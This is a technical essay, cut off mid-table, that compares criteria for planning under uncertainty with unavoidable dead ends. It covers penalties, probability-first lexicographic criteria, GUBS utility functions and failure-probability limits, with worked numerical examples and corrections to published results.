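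The threshold can be large even without extreme costs, because it also rises as the two policies' goal probabilities get closer. With the original costs of 1 and 3, the threshold is 2/0.1 = 20 if the risky action fails one time in ten, 2,000 if it fails one time in a thousand, and 2 million if it fails one time in a million. It has no upper limit, because the gap in goal probability can be arbitrarily small.

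In their river experiment, Freire and Delgado also tried 72 penalties between 1 and 10,000. They report that at the strongest current, the agent took the bridge under their other two models but not under the penalty model, even with the largest penalties. This can happen because, with D at 10,000, the agent accepts an extra cost of 100 only if doing so lowers its probability of failure by more than one percentage point. An agent that walks far enough from the waterfall before swimming may already have less than a 1% chance of failure, so taking the bridge could not lower it by that much.

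Rules of thumb that set D from the costs alone can therefore fail in ordinary problems. Suppose a factory can follow either of two plans, with expected total costs of 500 + 0.05 × D and 180 + 0.1 × D. The first plan costs 320 more before penalties but fails 5% of the time instead of 10%, so the agent chooses it only when D is above 320/0.05 = 6,400. A designer who set D at ten times the cost of the more expensive plan would choose 5,000, and the agent would follow the plan that fails twice as often.

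Whether this is a defect depends on what the designer wants. If they want the highest probability of reaching the goal at any cost, they have to find a new penalty for each problem. But if they would not accept an extra cost of 2 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of failure, they have no reason to set D above 2 million, and the agent is right to take the risk.

### The penalty as a price on the goal

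One objection to the model is that a low D makes the agent abandon goals it could reach. In a problem with no dead ends, where reaching the goal costs at least 30, an agent with a penalty of 20 gives up at once, although it could be certain of success. In the factory, if those two plans are the only ones, the agent gives up whenever D is below 200, though both plans succeed at least nine times in ten. To prevent this in an ordinary SSP, D must be at least as large as the lowest achievable cost of reaching the goal from the state where that cost is highest, a figure the designer learns only by solving the problem.

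One possible reply draws on Kolobov and colleagues, who describe D as the price an agent puts on reaching the goal. In their concert example, incurring the penalty means deciding not to go and missing the pleasure of the performance. On this view, D reflects what the goal is worth to the agent, so the agent gives up only when reaching the goal would cost more than that. If the goal is worth 20, for example, it would be a mistake to incur a cost of 30 to reach it.

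The reply works if the designer chose D to reflect the value of reaching the goal, but not if they chose it to keep the expected cost finite or to make the planner run faster. In those cases, the agent gives up for a reason unrelated to the goal's value.

A more serious difficulty is that the model applies the same penalty D to giving up as to entering a dead end. Suppose that a parcel delivery is worth 20 and the drone making it is worth 5,000. Halfway there, the drone meets a storm. Turning back loses only the value of the delivery, 20. Flying on costs 1 and ends in a crash half the time, so the average loss is 1 + 0.5 × (5,000 + 20) = 2,511. The drone should therefore turn back.

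With D at 20, turning back costs 20 and flying on costs 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, so the drone flies on. If a designer raises D to 5,020 to cover the drone as well, turning back costs 5,020 and flying on costs 2,511, so the drone still flies on, and its apparent saving is much larger. The higher penalty doesn't make the drone more careful because it applies equally to a drone that returns undamaged. Only a D below 2 would make it turn back, but then it would never attempt a delivery that cost more than 2.

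The designer can solve this within the model by charging for the damage separately. Flying on has a one-in-two chance of destroying a drone worth 5,000, so that action should cost 1 + 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,501. D can then stay at 20, the value of the delivery. The total expected cost is 2,501 + 0.5 × 20 = 2,511 for flying on and 20 for turning back. These figures match the owner's expected losses, and the drone turns back because that costs less.

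## Putting the chance of success before cost

A designer who wants the highest possible chance of success can tell the agent to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, instead of searching for a large enough penalty. The simplest criterion of this kind, MAXPROB, ignores cost. The international planning competitions of 2006 and 2008 used it to judge planners. It also suits problems in which nobody can estimate the costs. Kolobov gives the example of powering down a nuclear reactor, where it is hard to put a cost on inserting a control rod or adjusting the coolant level, but easy to tell whether the reactor has shut down.

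### Maximising the probability alone

Let P\*(s) be the highest goal probability that any policy can achieve from state s. At every goal state P\*(s) = 1, and at every other state

P\*(s) = max over actions a of { Σ T(s, a, s′) × P\*(s′) }

This is the Bellman equation with a maximum instead of a minimum and no cost term. A dead end is a state where P\* is zero.

Removing the cost term makes the equation harder to solve. Suppose the robot at the door with the weak lock can wait as well as push. Waiting leaves everything as it is, while a push opens the door half the time and jams the lock the other half. With s for the working door and d for the jammed one, the equations are

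P(s) = max{ P(s), 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × P(d) }

P(d) = P(d)

The correct solution is P(s) = 0.5 and P(d) = 0, but P(s) = 1 and P(d) = 1 also satisfy both equations, as do infinitely many other pairs. Value iteration stops when an update changes nothing, so if it starts from a guess of 1 everywhere, it stops at once and returns certain success for the robot. In an ordinary SSP, the cost of waiting prevents this, because each update adds that cost to the estimate until pushing has the lower estimated cost. Value iteration fails for the same reason in Bertsekas and Yu's example of an agent that can stay put for free.

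Kolobov calls a set of non-goal states a "trap" if the agent can move among them forever at no cost. In MAXPROB no action has a cost, so any loop that avoids the goal can be a trap.

Starting with an estimate of 0 at every non-goal state gives the right values, because the estimates then rise only when there is a route to the goal. The estimate for the door, for example, goes from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. But heuristic search can't start this way because it needs optimistic estimates, which here means probabilities that are too high.

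Correct values do not guarantee a correct policy. Once P(s) is 0.5, waiting and pushing both have a value of 0.5, since a robot that waits can still push later. A robot that always waits therefore chooses an action with the highest value at every step but never gets through the door. Teichteil-Königsbuch describes the same problem in his example with a 95% chance of success, where one of the actions at the start leaves the agent in place. Taking that action once preserves the 95% chance, but a policy that always takes it never reaches the goal.

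Kolobov's algorithm for such problems, FRET ("Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps"), removes the traps as it finds them. For MAXPROB, he first gives every state an extra action that ends the process, with a reward of 1 at a goal and 0 anywhere else. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run heuristic search from an optimistic guess until the estimates stop changing.
2. Collect all the actions that currently look best, and find any loops that none of these actions leaves.
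3. Merge each such loop into a single state, keeping only the actions that lead out of it.
4. Repeat until there are no such loops left.

At the weak-locked door, the initial guess is 1 for both states. Staying at the jammed door, d, looks better than ending the process, which has a value of 0, so d is a trap. FRET removes the option of staying, and P(d) falls to 0. Pushing now has a value of 0.5, but waiting still appears to have a value of 1, so s becomes a trap too. Once FRET removes waiting, P(s) falls to the correct value of 0.5. FRET extracts a policy by working backwards from the goal, giving each state a best action that can lead to a state already connected to the goal.

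Kolobov compared FRET with value iteration on Exploding Blocks World, a competition domain in which blocks can blow up and destroy what the planner needs. With 2 gigabytes of memory, FRET solved the first six of 15 problems and value iteration solved four. FRET also solved the sixth problem faster than value iteration solved the fourth.

### Cost as a tie-breaker

MAXPROB ignores cost, so it ranks a plan that costs 10 the same as one that costs 10,000 if both have the same chance of success. A lexicographic criterion maximises goal probability first, then uses cost to choose among policies that tie. Kolobov rejects an alternative in which the user chooses from a list of every policy that no other policy beats on both probability and cost, because computing such a list is generally intractable.

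To break ties by cost, the planner needs a finite cost for policies that sometimes fail, but their ordinary expected cost may not be finite. Two 2012 papers independently proposed averaging the cost over successful runs only. Kolobov and colleagues named their version iSSPUDE, for a stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty. Teichteil-Königsbuch named his S3P, for "stochastic safest and shortest path".

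In his example, the best policy reaches the goal at a cost of 1 in 90% of runs and at a cost of 2 in another 5%. The remaining 5% fail. The average over the successful runs is

(0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

Another policy has the same chance of success, but its first action costs 2 instead of 1, so its successful runs cost 1.95/0.95 ≈ 2.05 on average. (The paper gives 1.85, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect which policy is chosen.) If every step in the dead end cost 1 and the run never ended, both policies would have infinite expected total cost, but the average costs of their successful runs would stay the same.

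If some policy is certain to reach the goal, the best policies have no failed runs to leave out, so the criterion selects the same policies as minimizing ordinary expected cost.

### Solving for probability, then for cost

Kolobov and colleagues solve an iSSPUDE problem by turning it into an ordinary SSP:

1. Find P\*(s), the highest achievable goal probability, for every state.
2. In each state, keep only the actions that attain it, meaning those for which Σ T(s, a, s′) × P\*(s′) equals P\*(s).
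3. Delete the dead ends and replace each remaining transition probability with T(s, a, s′) × P\*(s′) / P\*(s).
4. Solve the resulting problem for the lowest expected cost, using the original action costs.

The formula in step 3 applies Bayes' rule to give the probability that an action led to s′, given that the run eventually reached the goal. A state from which success is likely gets more weight than before, and a dead end gets none. Step 2 kept only the actions for which these new probabilities add up to 1.

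The new problem meets both standard SSP assumptions. It has no dead ends, so the agent can reach the goal with certainty from every state, and every action has a positive cost, so a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost. Step 2 keeps the robot's waiting action because it preserves the 0.5 chance of success, but waiting forever now has infinite cost, so the robot pushes. Kolobov proves that any optimal policy for the new problem also maximizes the probability of reaching the goal in the original one.

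Teichteil-Königsbuch's algorithm, GPCI (Goal-Probability and -Cost Iteration), follows the same two stages and also needs positive costs. His definition of S3P, however, allows zero and negative costs, which can leave a problem without a best policy. Kolobov demonstrates this with a loop that adds reward each time the agent repeats it before heading for the goal. The agent has a 0.3 chance of success however many times it repeats the loop, and n repetitions bring an average reward of 7n − 2 in successful runs, so repeating it once more is always better.

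Teichteil-Königsbuch avoids this by considering only policies that assign one fixed action to each state. The action can't depend on how many laps have been completed, and there are finitely many such policies, so one must be the best. Finding it can still be very slow. Kolobov proves the problem is NP-hard, and his own algorithms check every such policy in turn.

### Whether to count the cost of failed runs

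Averaging cost over successful runs can understate a plan's cost when most of its high-cost runs fail, because the average leaves those runs out. An example, constructed here to separate the criteria, has two actions with the same probability of reaching the goal. Action x either succeeds at once or leads to a dead end. Action y either succeeds at once or leads to state m, where the only action costs 3 and succeeds with probability 1/6. If that action fails, the agent is in a dead end.

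| | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the action | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of succeeding at once | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| What happens otherwise | Dead end | State m, with one more try |
| Goal probability | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5 |
| Average cost of successful runs | 2 | 1.6 |
| Average cost of all runs, up to success or failure | 2 | 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 |

The two-stage algorithm gets the 1.6 by reweighting the transitions. Under y, the probability of going straight to the goal becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and that of going to m becomes 0.6 × (1/6)/0.5 = 0.2. The cost is therefore 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6. The agent actually makes the extra try in 60% of runs, but five out of six of those runs fail, and the average excludes failed runs.

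iSSPUDE and S3P therefore choose y, although x succeeds just as often and costs less overall. They would still choose y if the extra try cost 4.9, when y would cost 3.94 per run, almost twice as much as x.

Whether y is a sensible choice depends on what the cost measures. If the cost is a parcel's delivery time, and the recipient cares about speed only when the parcel arrives, leaving out failed runs is reasonable. If the cost is fuel or money, the owner spends it whether or not the run succeeds, and should prefer x.

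*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) proposes a criterion that prefers x, called MCMP ("Min-Cost given Max-Prob"). It also maximises the probability of reaching the goal first, but then minimises expected cost over all runs, including failed ones. A failed run's cost is counted only until it reaches the dead end, because the total would otherwise be infinite.

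The 2017 paper describes MCMP as "perhaps even more natural" than the earlier criteria. This can be reconciled with Teichteil-Königsbuch's earlier objection to counting failed runs, because the misleading costs in his grid experiments were those that kept accumulating after the agent had failed. The costs an agent incurs before failing are part of the cost of the attempt.

### What a very large penalty achieves

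A large finite penalty D leads to the same choice as MCMP. Two policies with the same goal probability have the same expected penalty, however large D is. The choice between them therefore depends only on their expected costs up to success or failure, including the costs of failed runs.

In the example, x costs 2 + 0.5 × D in total. Action y costs 1 + 0.6 × D if the agent gives up at m, and 2.8 + 0.5 × D if it makes the extra try. The best choice at the start therefore depends on D as follows:

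| Penalty D | Best choice at the start | Goal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Give up | 0 |
| Between 2.5 and 10 | y, giving up at m | 0.4 |
| Above 10 | x | 0.5 |

At m, the extra try is worth making only when the penalty D is above 18. That doesn't affect the choice at the start, because the agent takes x for every D above 10 and so never reaches m.

This contradicts Theorem 7 of the 2012 paper, in which Kolobov and colleagues claimed that above some finite penalty, the penalty model and iSSPUDE have exactly the same set of optimal policies. Their proof sketch argues that as the penalty D rises, a policy with a lower chance of success eventually stops being optimal because its cost is too high. That is correct, but the argument doesn't cover policies with equal chances of success, and the two models can rank these policies differently. In the example, iSSPUDE selects y, while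 the penalty model selects x at every penalty above 10.

In a correction on the paper's web page, Kolobov and colleagues state that Theorem 7 is wrong and refer readers to Theorem 5.20 in Kolobov's dissertation. They don't explain the error. Theorem 5.20 establishes the penalty threshold and keeps only the part of Theorem 7 that the proof sketch supports. It guarantees that the penalty model will select a policy with the highest possible goal probability, but doesn't specify which one if several are tied.

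The 2012 paper also concluded that successful runs would have the same average cost under both models. That is wrong too, because the averages in the example are 2 for x and 1.6 for y. Raising the penalty beyond the threshold therefore won't necessarily produce the policy whose successful runs have the lowest average cost.

### How long the planning takes

The penalty may still be preferable because it can be much faster. Kolobov and colleagues tested a penalty of 500 on problems 1 to 6 of Exploding Blocks World and problems 1 to 15 of Drive, another competition domain. On these 21 problems, the penalty method was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method.

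The gap was widest where the agent could reach the goal with certainty. The optimistic initial estimate of 1 is correct in that case, but the planner still has to check that it isn't too high. When every state has an estimate of 1, every action looks equally good, so the planner has to check every state the agent could reach and every action it could take there. A planner that minimises cost can ignore most of these states and actions because their estimated cost is high.

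The comparison slightly favours the penalty method. That method could use a heuristic that estimates costs, which doesn't help maximise a probability, and it relied on a guess that a penalty of 500 was large enough. Kolobov and colleagues also point out that fast SSP algorithms assume that some policy reaches the goal with certainty, while the two-stage method proves that one does.

The dissertation presents these experiments as a comparison between the penalty model and MAXPROB, and claims only that a penalty of 500 produced the highest goal probability. The paper had also claimed that the resulting policies were optimal for iSSPUDE. In both accounts, the difference in speed comes from the search for the highest probability, which is the slow part of the two-stage method.

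Teichteil-Königsbuch found that the two-stage approach can also be faster. On his grid problems with closing doors, GPCI took less time than value iteration and a standard heuristic search algorithm, both using discounted costs, even though GPCI uses no heuristic. He attributes this to the time the other algorithms spent optimising the costs of runs that never reach the goal.

Trevizan and colleagues solve MCMP using heuristic search on the "dual" form of the problem, in which the unknowns are how many times the agent is expected to take each action in each state. The expected total cost is the sum of these numbers weighted by the action costs. The goal probability is also a weighted sum of them, so a planner can maximise it and then minimise cost while keeping it at that maximum. They report that their method runs up to ten times as fast as the best existing ones.

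### Paying any price for a tiny improvement

Under all the lexicographic criteria, no saving can make up for even the smallest loss of goal probability, a ranking many people would reject. Suppose the private jet costs 19,700 more than the scheduled flight and raises the chance of reaching the concert by only one in a million. A lexicographic agent would charter the jet, even at ten times the price. To make the same choice at the original price, an agent with a finite penalty D would need D to be above 19,700/0.000001, or 19.7 billion, for a concert whose ticket cost 500.

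Putting the chance of success first gives time no more weight than money. Goal probability counts reaching the goal at any time, however late, so an agent will wait a year for calmer weather if that makes a river crossing even slightly safer. Freire and Delgado object to this kind of caution, and their GUBS model instead uses a utility function to trade off the chance of success against cost.

The criteria also put a lot of weight on differences that may not be real. When the transition probabilities come from data, two plans will rarely have exactly the same estimated chance of success. Sampling error alone may put one at 0.8000 and the other at 0.8001, and the agent will then choose the second however much more it costs. Cost may never affect the choice in such a problem, even though it is meant to be the second priority.

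Treating nearly equal probabilities as ties can leave an agent with no best plan if it compares plans two at a time. Suppose three plans have goal probabilities of 0.800, 0.804 and 0.808 and costs of 1, 2 and 3, and the agent treats any difference below 0.005 as a tie. It prefers the plan costing 1 to the plan costing 2, and the plan costing 2 to the plan costing 3. But it prefers the plan costing 3 to the plan costing 1, because their probabilities differ by 0.008. The designer can avoid this cycle by minimising cost among all plans within 0.005 of the highest probability, which selects the plan costing 2. This amounts to setting a limit on the probability of failure, so the chance of success no longer comes strictly first.

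Kolobov and colleagues defend putting the chance of success strictly before cost in the Everest climb by arguing that people value their own lives infinitely, but few people behave that way. Someone who did so consistently would never drive to a shop if a slower way of getting there were very slightly safer.

The strict ordering is easier to defend for the reactor. Suppose the possible shutdown procedures differ in cost by at most 10,000, and a failed shutdown would cost 10 billion. Any improvement of more than one in a million in the chance of success then justifies the extra cost. If the procedures' chances of success differ by more than that, an agent that puts the chance of success first makes the same choice as one that weighs it against cost, and nobody has to work out exactly how bad a failed shutdown would be.

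Even the smallest improvement in the chance of success can be worth the whole cost when the resource spent has no other use. A spacecraft making its final manoeuvre, for example, loses nothing by burning all its fuel to raise its chance of success by one in a billion.

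## Stating the trade-off in a utility function

An agent that puts the chance of success strictly first will accept any extra cost to raise that chance by one in a million. An agent with a fixed penalty D will give up a goal it is certain to reach if getting there costs more than D. Freire and Delgado designed GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics) to avoid both problems. A GUBS agent gives every possible run a score, called its utility, and chooses the policy with the highest average score, as expected utility theory recommends for choosing between gambles. A policy counts as a gamble because it can lead to many different runs, each with its own probability.

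### Scoring a run

The utility of a run with total cost C is

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal

U = u(C) if it does not

K is a constant bonus for success. The function u falls as the cost rises but never drops below a floor. Adding a constant to u doesn't change any choices, so we can set the floor to 0 and let R be the highest value of u. Freire and Delgado use u(C) = e^(−0.1 × C) in their experiments. Its highest value is 1, at zero cost, so R is 1. It falls to 0.37 at a cost of 10 and approaches 0 as the cost grows.

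They wanted any successful run to score higher than any failed one, and, of two successful runs, the one with the lower cost to score higher. The second requirement holds because u falls with cost. The first holds whenever K is greater than R, because a successful run scores at least K and a failed run at most R. With the exponential function, any K above 1 is enough, whatever the costs.

That proof covers even a failed run that costs nothing. *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta* (Crispino, 2023), a master's dissertation on GUBS, adds the condition that every action has a positive cost. A run that never reaches the goal then has infinite cost and scores 0. Any positive K is then enough to rank successful runs above failed ones, and a larger K matters only when the agent compares policies.

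GUBS ranks all failed runs equally, so it ignores their cost, as iSSPUDE and S3P do. In the earlier example, actions x and y both succeed half the time, but y costs more when it fails. Success adds 0.5 × K to the expected utility of each action. With the exponential function, the cost term adds 0.5 × u(2) = 0.41 for x and 0.4 × u(1) + 0.1 × u(4) = 0.43 for y, so the agent chooses y.

### How much reliability the agent will give up

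A GUBS agent can still choose a policy that fails more often, because a policy produces a mix of successful and failed runs, and much lower costs on the successful runs may outweigh a few extra failures. Freire and Delgado prove a limit on this trade-off. Let P be the probability that the more reliable policy reaches the goal, and P′ the probability that the less reliable one does.

1. At worst, the successful runs of the more reliable policy are so expensive that u adds nothing. Its average score is then K × P.
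2. At best, the successful runs of the less reliable policy cost nothing and score R + K each, while its failed runs score 0. Its average score is then P′ × (R + K).
3. The less reliable policy can win only if its best case beats the other's worst case, that is, if P′ × (R + K) > K × P.

Rearranging gives

P′/P > K/(K + R)

This condition does not depend on the policies' costs. Freire and Delgado apply it to one policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1,000 and another that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The ratio of the lower probability to the higher is 89/90. With R equal to 1, K/(K + 1) equals 89/90 when K is 89, so for any K above 89 the agent chooses the more reliable policy, even if that policy were to cost a million.

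For these costs and the exponential function, a K of about 81 is enough, so the general figure is not much higher than necessary. The fixed penalty D needed depends far more on the costs. If 1,000 and 1 are the policies' average costs over all runs, D has to exceed 999/0.01 = 99,900. If the first policy's average cost were 10,000, D would have to exceed 999,900.

When some policy is certain to reach the goal, the condition sets a minimum for the agent's chance of success. If K equals R, the best policy succeeds at least half the time. If R is 1, the minimum is 95% when K is 19 and 99% when K is 99.

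### A guarantee that a fixed penalty lacks

Crispino calls this kind of guarantee α-strong probability-to-goal priority. A criterion has it, for some number α between 0 and 1, if in every problem the chosen policy has at least α times the goal probability of any alternative. GUBS has it when

K ≥ R × α/(1 − α)

Lexicographic criteria satisfy this property with α equal to 1, since they never accept a lower goal probability. GUBS can match them only if R is 0, which means ignoring cost. For any fixed K, there are problems in which two policies' goal probabilities are so close that the less reliable policy has the higher expected utility.

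A fixed penalty D satisfies the definition only when α is 0, which guarantees nothing. However large D is, there is some problem where the agent gives up even though it could be certain of reaching the goal. Its goal probability is then 0 instead of 1, which rules out any α above 0. Crispino proves the same for discounting.

Crispino, Freire and Delgado illustrate the property in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* with someone who is at home at 11 a.m. and must reach the airport by 11 p.m. The probability of success is 0.999 if they leave at once, 0.998 if they leave two hours later, and 0 if they stay at home. A lexicographic agent always leaves at once. With α at 0.998, which requires a K of 499 if R is 1, a GUBS agent may choose either departure, depending on how it values the two hours, but it will not stay at home. K would have to exceed 998 for the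 agent to leave at once whatever the cost of waiting around.

### Why the cost already spent matters

Under the criteria in earlier sections, the best action depends only on the agent's present state. Under GUBS it also depends on how much the agent has already spent. In an example from Crispino, the agent reaches a state with two useful actions. One costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.7, and the other costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Either leads to a dead end if it fails. With K at 1 and the same exponential function as before, the average scores are:

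| Cost already spent | Cheap action | Reliable action | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.91 | Cheap |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.84 | Cheap |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.81 | Reliable |

An agent that has incurred no cost avoids the 19 units and takes the extra risk. Once it has incurred 20 units, it accepts the 19 units for the same gain in probability, because the exponential function has nearly flattened out. Further costs then lower the score very little, while the bonus for success is unchanged.

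This behavior looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people keep spending because they have already spent a lot. It is consistent with the utility function, but the function may not describe what the designer wants. People on a budget usually become more careful as their money runs out, whereas a GUBS agent eventually becomes less careful, because any decreasing function with a lower bound has to flatten out somewhere.

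The planner therefore has to treat "at the bridge, with a total cost of 10" and "at the bridge, with a total cost of 50" as different states. In this larger problem, an action that raises the total cost from C to C + c has a reward of u(C + c) − u(C), which is negative, and reaching the goal has a reward of K. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the run's utility, apart from a constant.

Since costs are positive, the total cost can only rise. Freire and Delgado's algorithm starts at a maximum total and works down to zero, so it has already computed the values at higher totals when it needs them. It counts any run that passes the maximum without reaching the goal as a failure, which makes the answer approximate. It also needs a lot of memory, since a grid of 500 cells with a maximum total of 1,000 has about half a million combinations of cell and cost.

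### The exponential case

Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, found a way to remove the approximation when u is exponential. They call this special case eGUBS. Its utility function is u(C) = e^(−λ × C), where the positive number λ sets how quickly utility falls with cost. (They write it with a negative λ and no minus sign.)

An exponential turns a sum of costs into a product, so the cost already spent can be separated from the cost to come. For a policy that depends only on the state, the average score from state s, after spending C, is

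e^(−λ × C) × V(s) + K × P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability of reaching the goal and V(s) is the average of e^(−λ × cost still to come), with failed runs counting as 0. As C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same, so when C is large enough, no difference in V can make up for a difference in P.

In Crispino's example, V is 0.633 for the cheap action and 0.108 for the reliable one. The cheap action therefore leads by 0.525 × e^(−0.1 × C) on cost, and the reliable action leads by 0.1 × K on the chance of success. With K at 1, the two are equal when C is 16.58. (The dissertation states a K of 0.1 but calculates with 1. With 0.1, the agent would switch at about 39.6.)

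Freire and colleagues prove that a cutoff of this kind exists for the whole problem. Once the agent has spent that much, its best policy no longer depends on the total: it maximises goal probability and uses V to break ties. Their algorithm, eGUBS-VI, has three stages:

1. Find the policy that puts goal probability first and breaks ties by V.
2. For each state and action, calculate the total spent beyond which the action can no longer improve on that policy. The largest of these totals is the cutoff.
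3. Work backwards from the cutoff to zero, choosing the best action for each state and each total.

The result is exact if the costs are whole numbers or fractions with a common denominator. The table can still be large, because the planner needs a separate policy for every possible total below the cutoff. Freire and colleagues tried policies that could change at only a few totals. With five well-chosen totals, the agent did almost as well as with the full table.

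Crispino's own exact algorithm, eGUBS-AO*, uses heuristic search to skip combinations of state and cost that the agent is unlikely to need, and it calculates a separate cutoff for each state. In his example, the agent incurs a cost of at least 2 getting from the start to the state with the two actions, so the cutoff at the start is 14.58. He reports that eGUBS-AO* can be faster when a good heuristic is available or the problem is very large, and that the simpler eGUBS-VI may do better otherwise.

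Both algorithms compute a complete policy before the agent moves. Crispino and colleagues developed an approximate alternative, UCT-GUBS, for agents that must act sooner. It simulates many runs from the current state, chooses the action with the highest average utility, and repeats this from the next state.

### The river experiment

Freire and Delgado also tried GUBS on the river crossing they used to test penalties and discounting. The grid is 5 cells wide and 100 long, with the waterfall at one end and the safe bridge at the other. The agent starts on one bank close to the waterfall, and its goal is on the opposite bank at the same end. Every move costs 1.

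They solved the problem for 83 values of K between 0 and 30, with the same three strengths of current. With K at 1, the GUBS agent reached the goal with a probability above 0.96 in all three currents. The theorem guaranteed only 0.5, because it must hold for the worst possible combination of costs.

With the two weaker currents, the three models offered similar trade-offs between goal probability and the average cost of successful runs. With the strongest current, the GUBS agent reached the goal less often than the others at the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to risk aversion in the utility function, but the function is risk-prone, as the 2019 paper says. It gives a certain cost of 10 a utility of 0.37 and an even chance of 0 or 20 an expected utility of 0.57, so the agent will accept a higher average cost for a chance of a low one.

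Freire and Delgado then reduced λ from 0.1 to values between 0.01 and 0.09, and the trade-off improved as λ fell. A smaller λ makes the curve straighter over the costs in the problem, so the agent's choices come closer to minimising average cost. The penalty model minimises average cost, counting failed runs, plus D times the probability of failure. Any policy as reliable as the one it selects must therefore have at least as high an average cost, so GUBS can at best match the penalty model on this measure.

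Freire and colleagues later added a 1% chance of falling into the river with every move along the bank, so that no route was certain. They also let a swimmer sometimes stay in place. They set K at 1, λ at 0.1 and the current parameter at 0.8, and compared eGUBS with the policy that puts goal probability first.

| Length of river | Criterion | Goal probability | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
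| 50 | Goal probability first | 0.921 | 47.8 |
| 50 | eGUBS | 0.917 | 38.7 |
| 100 | Goal probability first | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 | eGUBS | 0.959 | 61.6 |

On the longer river, the eGUBS agent cut the cost of a successful crossing by about a third and failed in only two more runs per thousand. Most people would probably accept that trade, but a lexicographic agent can't make it. The experiment doesn't show that GUBS is better than a fixed penalty, though, because an agent with a suitable D could also make this kind of trade.

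### Is K as arbitrary as D?

Freire and Delgado argue for GUBS on the grounds that a designer can choose K without knowing the problem. To set K, the designer could ask a user to compare two prospects, without first solving the problem. With R at 1, a certain success at unlimited cost scores K, while a chance p of a free success scores p × (1 + K). The two are equal when p is K/(K + 1). A user who would be equally happy with the certain success and a 95% chance of the free one should therefore set K at 19.

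But K only limits how much the agent may give up. Its choices within that limit depend on u and therefore on λ, which has to be scaled to the units and size of the costs. If a designer changes the costs from minutes to seconds, λ has to be 60 times smaller to leave the agent's choices unchanged. Freire and colleagues accept that someone has to elicit both the utility function and K from the user.

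The connection with D is close when costs are small compared with 1/λ. In that range e^(−λ × C) is approximately 1 − λ × C, and the average score of a policy is approximately

P × (1 + K) − λ × (average cost, counting failed runs as 0)

Dividing by λ doesn't change which policy is best, and it shows that the agent values reaching the goal at about (1 + K)/λ units of cost. With K at 1 and λ at 0.001, that is 2,000 units, or 20 for each percentage point of goal probability. An agent with a penalty of 2,000 would trade cost against goal probability at the same rate, except that it would also count the cost of failed runs. The designer sets the value of reaching the goal in both cases, but in GUBS it depends on two numbers, K and λ.

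When costs are large compared with 1/λ, differences between them barely affect utility. With λ at 0.1, a route that costs 100 and one that costs 200 differ in utility by less than 0.00005. If K is 1, an agent will accept the extra cost of 100 to raise its chance of success by one in 20,000. A designer who picks λ without knowing the likely costs may therefore get an agent that behaves almost lexicographically.

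So K is less arbitrary than D in that it limits the loss of reliability in every problem. That limit is useful only if the designer would accept any cost to stay within it. Suppose the traveller with the concert ticket worth 500 can take a private jet that is certain to arrive in time or a scheduled flight that has an 80% chance. With R at 1 and K at 4 or more, the agent charters the jet at any price, even a billion. A penalty that reflects the value of the ticket would never lead to that choice, because it gives no guarantee about goal probability.

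Lowering K does not fully solve this. A failed run scores 0, the same as an unlimited cost, so a successful run at any finite cost scores higher. Crispino proves that, for any positive K, a policy with some chance of success always beats one with none. An agent with a low D might abandon a goal whose cost is acceptable. A GUBS agent never does, but it also never abandons a goal because the cost has become too high. That suits the reactor shutdown much better than the concert.

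The limit is also a ratio, which makes it strict when success is unlikely. With R at 1 and K at 19, an agent choosing between goal probabilities of 0.0010 and 0.0011 will choose the second whatever its cost, even though it gains only one more success per 10,000 attempts. The limit is relative to the best achievable probability, so it does little to restrict how often the agent fails. With K at 99, the agent keeps at least 99% of the best available chance of success, but if that chance is 0.6, it may still fail in about 41% of its runs.

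## Setting a limit on the probability of failure

GUBS limits failures only relative to the best available chance of success. A regulator or a customer is more likely to name the failure rate itself, such as at most one failed delivery in a hundred. The planner then has to minimise expected cost subject to a failure limit, L:

minimise c over all policies for which 1 − P ≤ L

Here c is again a policy's expected cost up to the moment it reaches the goal or fails. If L equals the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve, this is the MCMP criterion. A higher L lets the agent accept more failures to reduce cost. If L is below the lowest achievable probability, no policy qualifies, and the designer has to raise it.

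### How a limit becomes a penalty

The usual way to solve such a problem is to move the limit into the objective. The planner adds the amount by which the failure probability exceeds the limit, multiplied by a number called a Lagrange multiplier:

c + D × (1 − P − L)

The multiplier and the dead-end penalty can share the letter D because they affect the choice of policy in the same way. For a given D, the term D × L is the same for every policy, so dropping it doesn't change the choice and leaves c + (1 − P) × D, the total cost under a penalty of D. Here, though, the designer sets L instead, and the algorithm searches for D. It raises D when the policy it finds fails more often than L allows and lowers D when the policy fails less often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

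Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should start from a limit whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Their evidence comes from training neural networks, where the same choice between limits and penalties arises. In one task, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. An adjustable multiplier did so for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. (They accept that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.)

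They also argue that a stated limit makes engineers more accountable. Lowering a penalty from 500 to 300 looks like routine tuning, even if the agent then fails three times as often. If an engineer has to raise a stated limit from 1% to 3% instead, other people can see the change and question it.

### A policy that no penalty selects

An example worked here shows where limits and penalties part. An agent must choose one of three policies, with costs measured relative to the cheapest:

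| Policy | Failure probability | Cost | Total if D = 10 | Total if D = 20 | Total if D = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
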